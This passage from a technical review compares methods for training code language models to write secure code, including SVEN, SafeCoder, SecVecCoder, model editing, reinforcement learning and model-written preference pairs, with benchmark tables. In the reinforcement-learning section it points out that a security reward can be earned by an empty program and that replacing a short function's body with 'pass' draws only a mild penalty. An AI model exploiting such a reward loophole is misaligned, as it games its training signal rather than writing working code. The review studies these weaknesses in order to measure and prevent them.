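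The flaws CodeQL misses would matter less if it missed the same share before and after training, because the difference between the two rates would still be informative. That is doubtful for SafeCoder, because CodeQL also selected 465 of its 1,268 training pairs, so the measured gain may be larger than the real one. Adding unit tests does not correct this, so the joint rate of secure and working code can also be too high when CodeQL is the only security check.

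### Weak models and unfamiliar tasks

The re-evaluations may have tested SVEN and SafeCoder under unfavorable conditions. Dai and colleagues, for example, deliberately used small, older models to match earlier work. A model that can barely solve a task may fail it after even a slight disturbance from training.

The tasks also differ from those the methods were designed for. SVEN's 803 pairs cover nine types of flaw in short completions, whereas a BigCodeBench task may involve spreadsheets, log files or several libraries, and often gives no opportunity for any of the nine flaws. SecCodePLT+ is so hard that GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of its tasks. A language model wrote those tests from the outputs of one reference solution, so some correct programs that behave slightly differently may fail.

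SVEN also has to be tuned carefully for each model. He and Vechev set the weight of the KL term, which is meant to keep the generated code working, to 1.6 for CodeGen-2.7B but to 3.2 for two other models. They described the term as only an indirect way of preserving correctness and suggested rewarding models for passing unit tests instead.

Dai and colleagues reply that the problems come from the design of the methods and would remain with other models and tools. Deciding between these views requires testing better models on tasks like the original ones and judging each program on both security and whether it works.

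### Newer models and the same pairs

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on six coding models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 17 scenarios from CodeGuard+, a benchmark that adds unit tests to updated versions of the original scenarios. CodeQL again checked for the target flaw. They compared SVEN and SafeCoder with their own method, SecVecCoder. Each cell gives the security rate, then the joint rate:

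| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 75.9% / 66.5% | 86.8% / 75.8% | 93.6% / 77.9% | 98.6% / 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.1% / 60.0% | 80.8% / 64.0% | 96.2% / 75.3% | 98.8% / 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 69.4% / 57.6% | 80.9% / 49.4% | 82.8% / 69.4% | 84.5% / 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 76.5% / 66.1% | 82.4% / 75.5% | 88.9% / 79.3% | 76.9% / 68.2% |
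| StarCoder2-3B | 67.9% / 61.2% | 87.0% / 69.4% | 81.9% / 64.5% | 81.4% / 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 64.7% / 58.2% | 79.4% / 62.4% | 80.9% / 68.0% | 82.1% / 70.6% |

SVEN raised the joint rate on five of the six models and SafeCoder on all six, so the defenders are right that the methods can help when the model is competent and the task resembles the training data. But on average, SVEN added 11 points to the security rate and only 4.5 to the joint rate, while SafeCoder added 15.5 and 10.8. The share of programs that passed the unit tests fell on five of the six models with both methods.

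SecVecCoder uses the same 803 pairs but changes the model in a different way:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the secure versions and another on the insecure versions, then continue training both with LPO, so that the first copy prefers secure code and the second prefers insecure code.
2. Subtract the original model's weights from each copy. The two differences are called task vectors.
3. Add the secure vector to the original weights, and subtract 1.5 times the insecure one.

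This raised the joint rate on every model, by 17 points on average. The security rate rose slightly less, so the gain can't have come from replacing unsafe programs with broken ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested SecVecCoder without the insecure vector, which left only the model trained with LPO to prefer the secure versions. Its joint rate was 6 points higher than the original model's on average, but its security rate was only 2 points higher, and the security rate fell on two models. Much of the joint-rate improvement came from some models writing working code more often, perhaps because the training taught them the expected format. On these mined pairs, preference training alone did little for security, and most of SecVecCoder's advantage came from also moving the model away from the insecure copy.

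The numbers are less precise than they look. With only 17 scenarios, a single one going from always failing to always succeeding adds 6 points to the joint rate. Sampling 100 completions per scenario adds little precision, because the researchers used a low temperature, at which a model tends to write nearly the same program each time. They also chose the factor of 1.5 using results on these same scenarios, which probably favours SecVecCoder a little.

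Results for model editing are more mixed. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 710 of the same pairs, prompting each model with up to 150 tokens of the code preceding the fix and using the repaired continuation as the target. UltraEdit, the best of the three methods, calculates the weight changes directly instead of training over many steps, and takes less than two minutes. The editing methods often improved the security rate by 15% to 25%, but HumanEval scores fell, and fell further as edits accumulated.

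Sun and colleagues then added a round of ordinary programming training that protects the edits, a remedy similar to SafeCoder's. This version, SafeEdit, scored 12 to 16 points higher on HumanEval than UltraEdit and kept most of the security gain. They report that it also improves the joint rate on CodeGuard+.

The online reinforcement learning of Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, uses fix corpora without treating the pairs as preferences. They trained a model on PrimeVul, CrossVul and other corpora to recognise flaws, and used its verdicts to reward a second model for writing secure code. An empty program would always earn this reward, so they added another for staying close to the length of the original model's answer:

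| Change in number of lines | Reward |
|---|---|
| From 30% shorter to 50% longer | 1 |
| Between 30% and 50% shorter | −0.5 |
| Anything else | −2 |

A third reward measures how closely the structure of the program matches the original answer. Neither this reward nor the length rule tests whether the program works, but both penalize deleting large parts of it. The length rule is weak for very short functions. Replacing the body of the three-line RSA function with `pass` makes it only a third shorter, which incurs the milder penalty.

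Wu and colleagues measure success with a security rate weighted by correctness, which is similar but not identical to a joint rate. Their method improved this score by about 10% over the original models, while earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%.

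## General secure coding or memorized patches

Most of the security gains described so far come from tests of flaw types that the training pairs covered. A model may do well on such tests because it memorized some of the patches, learned a pattern that prevents only SQL injection, or learned to identify which data in a program an attacker controls. Only the last of these is likely to help it avoid flaws for which nobody has collected pairs.

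### Four things a model could learn

Suppose a training pair fixes an SQL injection like this:

```diff
-cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
+cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

The old version pastes the name into the command before the database receives it, so someone who enters a piece of SQL as their name can change what the command does. The new version sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a plain value. A model could learn at least four things from this pair, and each calls for a different test:

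| What the model learns | What it then does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the patch | Reproduces this line, including the project's own names | Start a training function and look for the exact fix |
| A surface cue | Treats an unquoted `%s` as a sign of good code | Rewrite the code without changing what it does |
| The usual remedy | Passes values separately in any program that queries a database | The same flaw type in new projects |
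| Reasoning about attackers | Works out which inputs a stranger controls and what they could do with them | Flaw types that were absent from training |

The usual remedy for SQL injection, sending user input to the database as a separate value, doesn't work when a website lets visitors choose which column to sort a list by. Databases accept data this way, but not column names. The safe solution is to compare the name with a list of permitted columns. A model that knows only the usual remedy has no reason to write that check, but one that works out what a visitor could do with the column name might.

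None of these tests is perfect. A model can pass a test on a held-out CWE because the safe function's name reveals that it is safe. It may also pass because it learned about attackers in pretraining and the pairs only made it use that knowledge more often. That would still help corpus builders, since they might then need to cover only a few flaw types.

### Memorized text

Fine-tuning can make a model memorize patches. In Yadav and Wilson's experiment, VulRepair reproduced roughly two thirds of the fixes that had leaked from the test data into its training data. However, VulRepair learned by imitating fixes rather than from preference pairs. SVEN and SafeCoder apply their security losses only to the changed tokens, so those losses don't directly train a model to memorize the rest of a function, but DPO doesn't mask the unchanged tokens.

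Repetition makes memorization more likely. After duplicating the samples of rare flaws, He and colleagues trained most models on the data twice and CodeLlama-7B five times. The only pair for CWE-732 could therefore appear 40 times in StarCoder-1B's training and 100 times in CodeLlama-7B's.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized code in eight open code models before any such fine-tuning, using 19 benchmarks, including CVEfixes. Their method assumes that memorized answers are brittle. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem, which it had memorized, and a recent BBC text from increasingly altered input. Its performance dropped abruptly on the poem but gradually on the news text.

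For vulnerability detection, they applied the same idea to code:

1. Take a function and make a series of altered versions, replacing more and more of its variable names with random ones. The program's behaviour stays the same.
2. Put the same question to the model three times for each version, and average the scores.
3. Record the largest drop in score from one version to the next.

This largest drop is the model's sensitivity on that function:

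```
sensitivity = max_k ( score_k − score_{k+1} )
```

High sensitivity suggests that the model depended on the exact text, although it can also mean that the model never understood the problem well. Sensitivity was below 0.1 for all eight models on CVEfixes, but mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 on the other five vulnerability benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned common vulnerability patterns instead of memorizing individual CVEs.

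Djiré and colleagues raise another explanation. A model may have trained on so many copies of the same code that it tolerates small changes without understanding the code any better. They also changed only the variable names, which may be too mild a test to expose some memorized functions.

Low sensitivity has two other possible causes. A model that calls every function vulnerable has a sensitivity of zero, because new variable names can't change its verdict. A steady decline in the score also produces low sensitivity. If the score fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in five equal steps, the sensitivity would be only 0.1. The low sensitivity on CVEfixes is therefore weak evidence that the models understand the vulnerabilities in it.

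Djiré and colleagues also studied a different stage of training. They tested the models as their developers had released them, without first tuning them on function pairs, to find out whether public benchmarks had leaked into the original training data. A model could show no trace of a patch after pretraining and then memorize it during a few passes through 803 pairs. For CVEfixes, the models also had to judge code, and a model can memorize a verdict without being able to write the patch, or the reverse.

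A fairly simple way to test patch recall directly would be to give the tuned model each training function up to the first changed token and count how often it writes the programmer's exact fix. Many fixes are easy to guess, such as 2048 for an RSA key size, so the untuned model should get the same prompts, and both models should also get functions whose fixes were not in the training data. If the tuned model improved over the untuned model much more on its training functions than on the others, and lost that advantage when the variables were renamed, it would have memorized patches. Fixes with arbitrary details, such as the wording of an error message, would be the most informative.

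### The same flaw in different surroundings

Memorization cannot easily explain SVEN's and SafeCoder's main results, because the test prompts were handwritten and came from different sources than the training pairs. He and Vechev also checked whether SVEN depended on the details of a prompt by making 16 variations of one SQL injection scenario, a web handler that removes an email address from every subscription list.

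Some variations changed only the appearance, with tabs instead of spaces or misspelled words. Others reworded or deleted the comments. The most demanding ones changed the surrounding code, for example by switching to another database library or placing an insecure database function just above the one to be completed. The original CodeGen model's security rate varied across these changes, but with SVEN it was 100% on all of them.

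This is good evidence that the model had learned the usual remedy for SQL injection and not just a cue in the prompt. A model that mostly copies its surroundings would tend to repeat an insecure example placed directly above the function. But all the variations describe the same small task, and SQL injection has the most pairs of any flaw in the training set, 204 of 803. The result may not hold for a flaw with fewer pairs, such as integer overflow, which has 43.

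### Flaw types left out of training

He and Vechev then tested CodeGen-2.7B on 17 CWEs that were absent from SVEN's training data. They took the scenarios from two earlier studies and reported each group separately. The table also shows the results when they steered the model towards insecure code:

| Flaw types | Scenarios | Original model | Steered to secure | Steered to insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
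| Nine in the training data | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Four held out | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Thirteen others held out | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The gain was 33 percentage points on the trained flaws, 24 on the first held-out group and 8 on the second. Steering towards insecure code transferred even less well to new flaws. It lowered the security rate by 22 points on the trained flaws, but by only 9 and 4 on the held-out groups. If the model had learned a general distinction between secure and insecure code, steering should have transferred in both directions.

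SVEN's effect also varied widely across the 29 held-out scenarios. It clearly helped in 11 and made little difference in most of the others. In one scenario, where the model has to save a file with restricted access (CWE-732), the security rate fell by 19.9 points.

One task involved array indexing and fell under CWE-119, the broad memory category that includes out-of-bounds reads and writes. SVEN's training data has 201 pairs for out-of-bounds reads and writes, so the model had already been trained on much the same flaw, though not under the CWE-119 label.

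SVEN also helped in all three scenarios for CWE-502, in which a program turns untrusted data back into working objects without checking it. The test programs read data in YAML, a text format often used for settings:

```python
payload = yaml.load(payload)         # the insecure version
payload = yaml.safe_load(payload)    # the secure version
```

SVEN's training data contains no calls to `safe_load`, but it contains other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, which He and Vechev think is the likely reason for the improvement. If so, the model learned to prefer functions with "safe" in their names. That preference is useful as long as library authors name their safe functions this way, but it would not lead a model to pass the value separately, as in the SQL example, because that fix has no special name.

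The third success, on CWE-798, is harder to assess. The task is to check whether a user is a moderator. The original model often wrote the password "admin" into the code, while SVEN more often wrote code that reads the correct password from a settings file.

The password is no longer in the source code, so the program avoids the target flaw. None of the nine CWEs used in training covers hard-coded passwords, which makes this the best sign of general caution in He and Vechev's examples. However, the program compares the user's input with a plain-text password in a file, and anyone who obtains the file can read every moderator's password. A model that reasoned about attackers would have stored a hash of each password instead.

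SafeCoder's results on held-out flaws are much weaker. He and colleagues tested four models on 15 scenarios covering ten CWEs that SafeCoder's data lacks:

| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |

The four models gained an average of 1.6 points, compared with 21 to 29 points each on the main scenarios. With only 15 scenarios, even Mistral's improvement could come from one or two tasks. He et al. concluded that SafeCoder does not generalize strongly from one CWE to another.

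A second experiment supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues trained two models without the 465 pairs they had collected themselves, leaving only He and Vechev's 803. The security rate on the main scenarios dropped from 92.1% to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 69.2% for Phi-2. StarCoder-1B did poorly on CWEs that the 803 pairs don't cover.

Those CWEs account for 30 of the 60 scenarios. If the entire loss came from them, it would average 36 points per scenario for StarCoder-1B and 43 for Phi-2. Some of it may have come from another 12 scenarios, which test familiar flaws in JavaScript, Ruby, Java or Go. The 803 pairs contain only Python, C and C++, so a loss on those 12 scenarios would mean that even the usual remedy did not transfer to other programming languages.

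Phi-2's 69.2% is slightly below the 69.9% it reached after ordinary tuning without security pairs, so any gains on the nine covered flaws were either small or offset by losses on the rest.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably the choice of held-out flaws. He and colleagues began with the same 17 CWEs as He and Vechev, but their new training data covered seven of them, including CWE-119 and CWE-502. They moved those seven to the main test and held out the other ten. The seven they moved included seven of the 11 scenarios in which SVEN had clearly helped, so SafeCoder had to generalize to flaws on which SVEN had mostly failed too.

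The baselines also differ. He and Vechev compared SVEN with the original CodeGen model, while He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with models that had already undergone ordinary instruction tuning, which can improve security by itself. In two of the YAML scenarios, ordinary tuning raised StarCoder-1B's security rate from 35.1% and 27.6% to 100%, so SafeCoder would have had no room to improve in those scenarios if CWE-502 had stayed on the held-out list. SVEN's success on CWE-502 is also less impressive because general programming examples can produce the same change.

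The training methods may also matter. SVEN's two short sequences have little capacity to learn a separate repair for each flaw, so SVEN might learn a general preference for careful-looking code. SafeCoder trains the model's own weights, which gives it more capacity to learn each repair individually. This is speculation, because the direct comparison of the two methods used the main scenarios, whose flaws were in the training data.

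The generation results are consistent with the model learning the usual fixes for the flaws in its training data, plus a few cues that sometimes help elsewhere. So far, adding pairs for more flaw types has improved security much more reliably than relying on transfer has.

### Telling a flawed function from its repair

Detection tests can better distinguish reasoning from reliance on surface cues, because a flawed function and its repaired version look mostly alike. In 2024, Ding and colleagues tested detectors on PrimeVul's pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. StarCoder2 did this for 2.3% of pairs.

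That number makes the model look worse than random guessing, which would get a quarter of the pairs right, probably because PrimeVul has about 33 harmless functions for every vulnerable one. A detector trained on such data can be right most of the time by labeling nearly every function harmless, but it will then get almost no pairs right.

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used more balanced data. They merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ part of CVEfixes, and built two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. Each dataset also has 19,418 harmless functions, which are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones in the first dataset and unrelated functions in the second. The researchers fine-tuned five models on each dataset and tested them on both.

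The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Each cell shows the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, then the share of harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. Some versions of the model gave only a verdict, while others explained it first:

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless examples in the test | Verdict only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4% / 22.8% | 61.2% / 26.7% |
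| Unrelated | Repaired | 97.5% / 94.4% | 63.4% / 59.7% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 72.4% / 62.5% | 49.3% / 43.0% |
| Repaired | Unrelated | 77.1% / 74.9% | 50.3% / 48.2% |

After training with unrelated functions, the model appears competent except on repaired code, nearly all of which it flags as vulnerable. Its accuracy on the test with repaired code was 58.1%, while calling every function vulnerable would have scored about 57%. The other four models behaved similarly. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap", in which a model learns what vulnerable code tends to look like without learning what makes it vulnerable.

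Training on repaired versions, which is closer to preference training, helped only a little. The model flagged 72.4% of the vulnerable functions and 62.5% of the repaired ones, a gap of 10 points. The gap was just 2 points on unrelated functions, so the training did not generalize to them.

#### A possible leak between the datasets

Part of the semantic trap may be memorization. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, and the harmless examples do not affect the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. Yet the first Qwen3-8B model flagged 84.4% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97.5% in the other. The other four models that gave only a verdict show similar jumps of 12 to 17 points. The two test sets must therefore contain different vulnerable functions.

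If Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, about nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the repaired-code test would have been in the other dataset's training data. The model could then have recognised those functions and flagged their repaired versions because they looked almost the same. The models that explained their verdicts rose by only 1 to 3 points, which would make sense if those models had memorized fewer labels.

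The 94.4% figure would then show how a model treats the repaired version of a function it has memorized as vulnerable, and would be a poor guide to how it treats unfamiliar code. This problem doesn't affect the models trained on repaired versions when they are tested on the same dataset, because Huang and colleagues kept everything from each commit on the same side of the split. Those models' gap of about 10 points is therefore more trustworthy than the 94.4% figure.

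Wrong labels lower the scores too. If 40% of the "vulnerable" functions in the test were harmless, the share Chen and colleagues found in their audit of DiverseVul, even a perfect detector would score about 77%. Mislabeling can therefore explain some of the gap between 57% and 100%, but probably not all of it.

#### Explanations, rewritten code and larger edits

Huang and colleagues trained some models to explain their verdicts, using explanations written by an advanced language model that had been given the correct answer, the CWE and the commit message. With this training, Qwen3-8B raised far fewer false alarms on repaired code but missed many more real flaws. It had become more cautious about flagging code, but no better overall at telling flawed code from repaired code. After training with unrelated functions, the gap between how often it flagged flawed code and how often it flagged repaired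 code was 3.1 points without explanations and 3.7 with them. After training with repaired versions, explanations reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 6.4.

When reasoning step by step, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 3.4 points on the repaired-code test before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on pairs with explanations raised its F1 score from 38.4% to 54.3% but widened the gap by only 3 points. Most of the F1 improvement came from flagging more functions of both kinds.

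Huang and colleagues then altered the test functions in seven ways that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming the function, adding comments or inserting code that can never run. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only a verdict, so they evidently relied to some extent on surface cues. It fell by about one point at most for the models that also explained their verdict, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that barely distinguishes vulnerable code from fixed code has little accuracy to lose.

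Qwen3-8B was also more accurate on larger repairs. In a separate experiment with complete pairs, its accuracy was 53.8% on the most similar pairs and 64.1% on the least similar ones. The model may be responding to the amount of changed text, but larger repairs are also easier for people to spot. The correlation between similarity and correct verdicts was also very weak, between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five verdict-only models.

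These figures allow a rough update of Ding and colleagues' 2.3%. Among the most similar pairs, Qwen3-8B flags 47.0% of the old versions and 39.4% of the new ones, so it must get both right in at least 7.6% of pairs. For the least similar pairs, the minimum is 28%. The newer model does better than StarCoder2 did, though on different data. All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

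#### New test data

A detector can also do well on the corpus it was trained on and then fail on new data. Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on BigVul, and its accuracy fell from 77.6% on BigVul's test data to 51.9% on BenchVul, where guessing would give about 50%.

The model trained on TitanVul showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58.4% on TitanVul's own test data and 76.7% on BenchVul. This is probably because BenchVul's pairs are reviewed and self-contained, which makes them an easier test for a model that has learned real patterns. The same kind of model can therefore learn patterns that hold up on new data if its training pairs are good enough, which counts against the idea that fix pairs can teach only the quirks of a corpus.

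### What a detector's failure implies for a generator

To pass a paired test, a detector must label the old version of a function vulnerable and the new version safe, even though the two may differ in a single line. If it estimates a 70% chance that the old version is vulnerable and a 65% chance for the new one, it flags both and gets the pair wrong, despite ranking them correctly. Preference training needs only the ranking, and so does a model choosing between two ways to continue a program. Low scores on paired tests therefore don't prove that a model has learned nothing useful from the pairs.

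A generator can also write safe code by using `safe_load` every time it reads YAML, or by checking every array index, without determining whether the data comes from an untrusted source. But a detector needs information about the caller to judge whether an unchecked index like the one in `get_score` is safe.

The failure matters more when a fix is right in some places and harmful in others, as with freeing memory. A habit of applying the fix won't help there, and the paired tests suggest that small models can't distinguish the two cases. The same weakness affects any method that uses a model to judge code, whether to filter training pairs or to reward a generator.

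ReVD trains a model to detect vulnerabilities, unlike SVEN and SafeCoder, and does so with preference training on PrimeVul's pairs. Better detection could help a model write safer programs, but a higher detection score would not show that it does. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model on both detection and generation before and after the training, using flaw types absent from the pairs.

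## Mined pairs compared with pairs written by models

Since 2024, many researchers have stopped mining fixes and instead had language models write the training pairs. They argue that mined pairs are scarce, often mislabeled and unlike the code the trained model would write. Models trained on model-written pairs usually score better on security, but most comparisons also change the training method or the amount of data.

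### Scarcity and the model's own distribution

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProSec* that SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits produced only 465 pairs. They attribute this to programmers often correcting unsafe lines before committing the code, which keeps both the mistake and the repair out of the project's history. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) also object in *Secure-Instruct* to the manual work of rebalancing and cleaning those pairs.

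The third argument is about the trained model's own distribution, meaning the kind of code it tends to write. Suppose a model usually makes RSA keys with a different library from the one in the mined pair:

```python
key = rsa.generate_private_key(public_exponent=65537, key_size=1024)
```

Training on the mined pair makes `bits=1024` less likely, but this model rarely writes that. Its usual mistake, `key_size=1024`, may remain just as likely, while the training shifts the probabilities of code in someone else's style. If the model wrote both halves of the pair, the rejected answer would be a mistake it makes and the chosen answer would be code it can already produce. Xu and colleagues therefore take both answers from the model they are training, to disturb its other abilities as little as possible. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) likewise builds a separate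 preference dataset for each model.

The argument is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test it in isolation, which would require answers to the same instructions from both the model in training and another model. DiSCo and Secure-Instruct, described below, both use code from other models and still improve security.

Some evidence also weighs against letting a model repair its own code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained a Mistral model to judge which of two programs is better, using training pairs that Llama models had drafted and revised. The judge chose the secure program in 95.7% of 207 test pairs when a small model drafted and a large one revised, 89.4% when the large model did both, and 87.0% when the small model did both. ProSec may avoid some of this problem, because the model receives an analyser's report before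 it attempts a repair.

### Three ways to write the pairs

**DiSCo** is the dataset of Python pairs from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. Hasan and colleagues found that a simple request for an insecure program and its secure version mostly gave easy examples of common flaws. They used a more detailed procedure:

1. Collect 534 security issues from MITRE's CWE website and the manuals for CodeQL and Bandit, and list 75 Python libraries that are prone to security mistakes.
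2. Combine issues and libraries into prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o writes a programming task, an insecure solution and a secure one, with an explanation of both.
3. Run CodeQL and Bandit on the secure solution, and have GPT-4o revise it once in response to any warnings.

This gave 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWEs. The analysers flagged 37.4% of the "secure" solutions before the revision and 12.7% after. When StarCoder2 was trained with the LPO loss on the unrevised pairs, 30.7% of its programs on SecurityEval were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the revised pairs. Three rounds of revision reduced the flagged share to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began to over-engineer its code, and the trained model then solved fewer ordinary programming problems.

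**ProSec** uses another model only to write the tasks:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations in which a given CWE tends to arise in a given language.
2. It combines these with ordinary programming instructions, to make natural-sounding tasks that invite the flaw without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 for each CWE and kept the 2,000 most varied.
3. The model in training answers each task several times. An answer that a static analyser flags becomes a rejected answer.
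4. The same model receives its flawed code and the analyser's report, and writes a repair. If the analyser finds nothing wrong with the repair, it becomes the chosen answer.

Xu and colleagues decided against choosing one of the model's answers that had no flaw in the first place, though that would have been simpler. They explain why using a task to list the files in a directory. The flawed program puts the user's input into a system command, so an attacker can add a command of their own. Another answer might run a fixed example command and ignore the user's input. The analyser would find no flaw in that answer, but the model wouldn't learn from it how to handle the input safely.

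ProSec also includes companion pairs that teach the model when not to apply a repair. They use the ordinary instruction, with the ordinary answer as chosen and the security repair as rejected. Without them, a model might escape text that it only prints on the command line. When Xu and colleagues used a tenth of the available companion pairs, 5.9% of the model's programs were vulnerable, but it scored 15.3% on ordinary programming problems. With seven tenths, the share of vulnerable programs rose to 25.6% and the score to 45.1%.

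**Secure-Instruct** starts from MITRE's descriptions and code examples for 44 CWEs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote ten vulnerable programs for each of 78 combinations of CWE and language, 1,560 in all. CodeQL and SonarQube, another static analyser, both confirmed the flaw in only 475. The two models then wrote repairs, which the analysers also checked. Li, Rabbi and colleagues removed near-copies of the test tasks, leaving 856 pairs that cover 25 CWEs.

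They also built a larger set of 15,600 secure programs, with no insecure versions, by asking directly for secure code and keeping the programs that both analysers accepted. The set covers all 44 CWEs and cost about $224 to generate.

DiSCo and Secure-Instruct both prompt a model to write a flaw, while ProSec uses flaws the model introduces by mistake. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) includes both kinds in its dataset, CodeSec-Pairs. Some of the vulnerable programs come from the same ordinary prompt as the safe ones, and others come from a prompt that describes the weakness. A flaw written on request may be more obvious than one the model introduces by accident.

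### Direct comparisons with mined pairs

All three studies that directly compare code generators use SafeCoder's data or models to represent mined pairs. SafeCoder's data includes He and Vechev's 803 pairs, but none of the studies tested those pairs separately.

| Model-written side | Same loss as the mined side? | Same amount of data? |
|---|---|---|
| ProSec, random subset | Yes | Yes |
| ProSec, full set | Yes | No, about 7 times as much |
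| Secure-Instruct, pairs | Yes | Roughly, 856 against 1,268 pairs |
| Secure-Instruct, secure programs only | No | No, 15,600 programs |
| DiSCo | No | No, 9,987 pairs |

#### ProSec data against SafeCoder data

Xu and colleagues trained the same models separately on SafeCoder's and ProSec's data using SimPO, the variant of DPO on which LPO builds. They tested the models on 694 CyberSecEval prompts, limited to combinations of language and CWE that SafeCoder also covers. For Phi-3-mini, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6% to 44.7% with SafeCoder's data and to 33.5% with ProSec's. For CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, it fell from 52.0% to 40.3% and 26.0%, respectively.

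They then made the datasets equal in size, using Phi-3-mini and a random sample of the test prompts:

| Training data | Vulnerable programs | Score on ordinary programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| SafeCoder | 33.1% | 43.4% |
| SafeCoder plus ProSec's companion pairs | 34.4% | 46.1% |
| ProSec, same size as SafeCoder | 28.9% | 47.0% |
| ProSec, full | 25.0% | 45.2% |

About half of the 8.1-point gap between the full ProSec set and SafeCoder's data disappears when the two sets are the same size. The remaining 4.2 points are the best evidence that model-written pairs are better for reasons other than their number. But the same analyser selected ProSec's pairs and scored the test, so the model trained on those pairs may partly have learned to write code that passes that analyser.

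The choice of loss matters about as much as the choice of data. When Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on ProSec's pairs with DPO instead of SimPO, 34.7% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable, slightly more than with SafeCoder's much smaller dataset and SimPO. They tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO, which may explain some of the difference. SimPO also has no changed-token mask, so it may suit SafeCoder's pairs less well than SafeCoder's own loss does.

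#### Secure-Instruct against SafeCoder

Li, Rabbi and colleagues compared their models against the two released with SafeCoder. Their benchmark, CWEBench, uses CodeQL to measure the security rate in 93 scenarios. CWEval measures the joint rate on 119 tasks, using tests for both security and correct behaviour.

| Model and test | Original | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, pairs | Secure-Instruct, secure only |
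|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, CWEBench | 47.6% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | 8.9% | 7.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B, CWEBench | 51.5% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CWEval | 12.5% | 11.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 23.0% | 31.3% | 31.6% | 25.9% |

SafeCoder and the 856 pairs are the most closely matched, because both used SafeCoder's loss. On CWEBench, the model-written pairs led by 3.8 points on CodeLlama and 0.9 on Mistral, a small lead for a benchmark built around the same 44 CWEs as the training data. Their lead on CWEval is more impressive, at about 19 tasks on CodeLlama and 8 on Mistral, and an analyser's quirks can't explain it because CWEval runs the code.

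The same pairs worked less well on two other models, which had no SafeCoder version for comparison. CodeGen2-7B's security rate on CWEBench rose only from 48.8% to 49.0%, and its HumanEval score fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. StarCoder-1B became more secure, but its HumanEval score fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Model-written pairs can therefore also make a model worse at writing working code.

Li, Rabbi and colleagues also reduced the secure-only set to about the size of the paired one. The average security rate on CWEBench was 59.8% with secure programs alone and 59.5% with pairs, so including the insecure programs had no measurable benefit. The secure-only sample covered more combinations of CWE and language, which may have made up for the missing insecure versions. In He and colleagues' experiments on mined pairs, by contrast, penalizing insecure tokens added 5 to 12 points.

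#### DiSCo against SafeCoder

Hasan and colleagues again measured the share of insecure programs with CodeQL and Bandit. Each cell gives this share for the original model, then for SafeCoder, then after ordinary fine-tuning on DiSCo:

| Model | SecurityEval | LLMSecEval | Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% / 50.9% / 29.3% | 58.6% / 64.3% / 36.8% | 95.2% / 87.6% / 64.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% / 51.7% / 31.1% | 47.8% / 69.2% / 42.5% | 97.9% / 66.1% / 83.0% |
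| Mistral-7B | 54.6% / 50.3% / 27.4% | 60.4% / 49.5% / 35.8% | 100.0% / 94.9% / 84.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% / 49.8% / 31.6% | 65.8% / 68.6% / 40.1% | 100.0% / 86.7% / 93.6% |

DiSCo did much better than SafeCoder on the first two benchmarks, but SafeCoder did better on Asleep for CodeLlama and StarCoder2. In those two cases, SafeCoder also did better than models trained on DiSCo's data with DPO or SimPO. Models trained on DiSCo's data with LPO produced a smaller share of insecure code than SafeCoder's in every comparison, although SafeCoder's versions of three of the four models solved more HumanEval problems.

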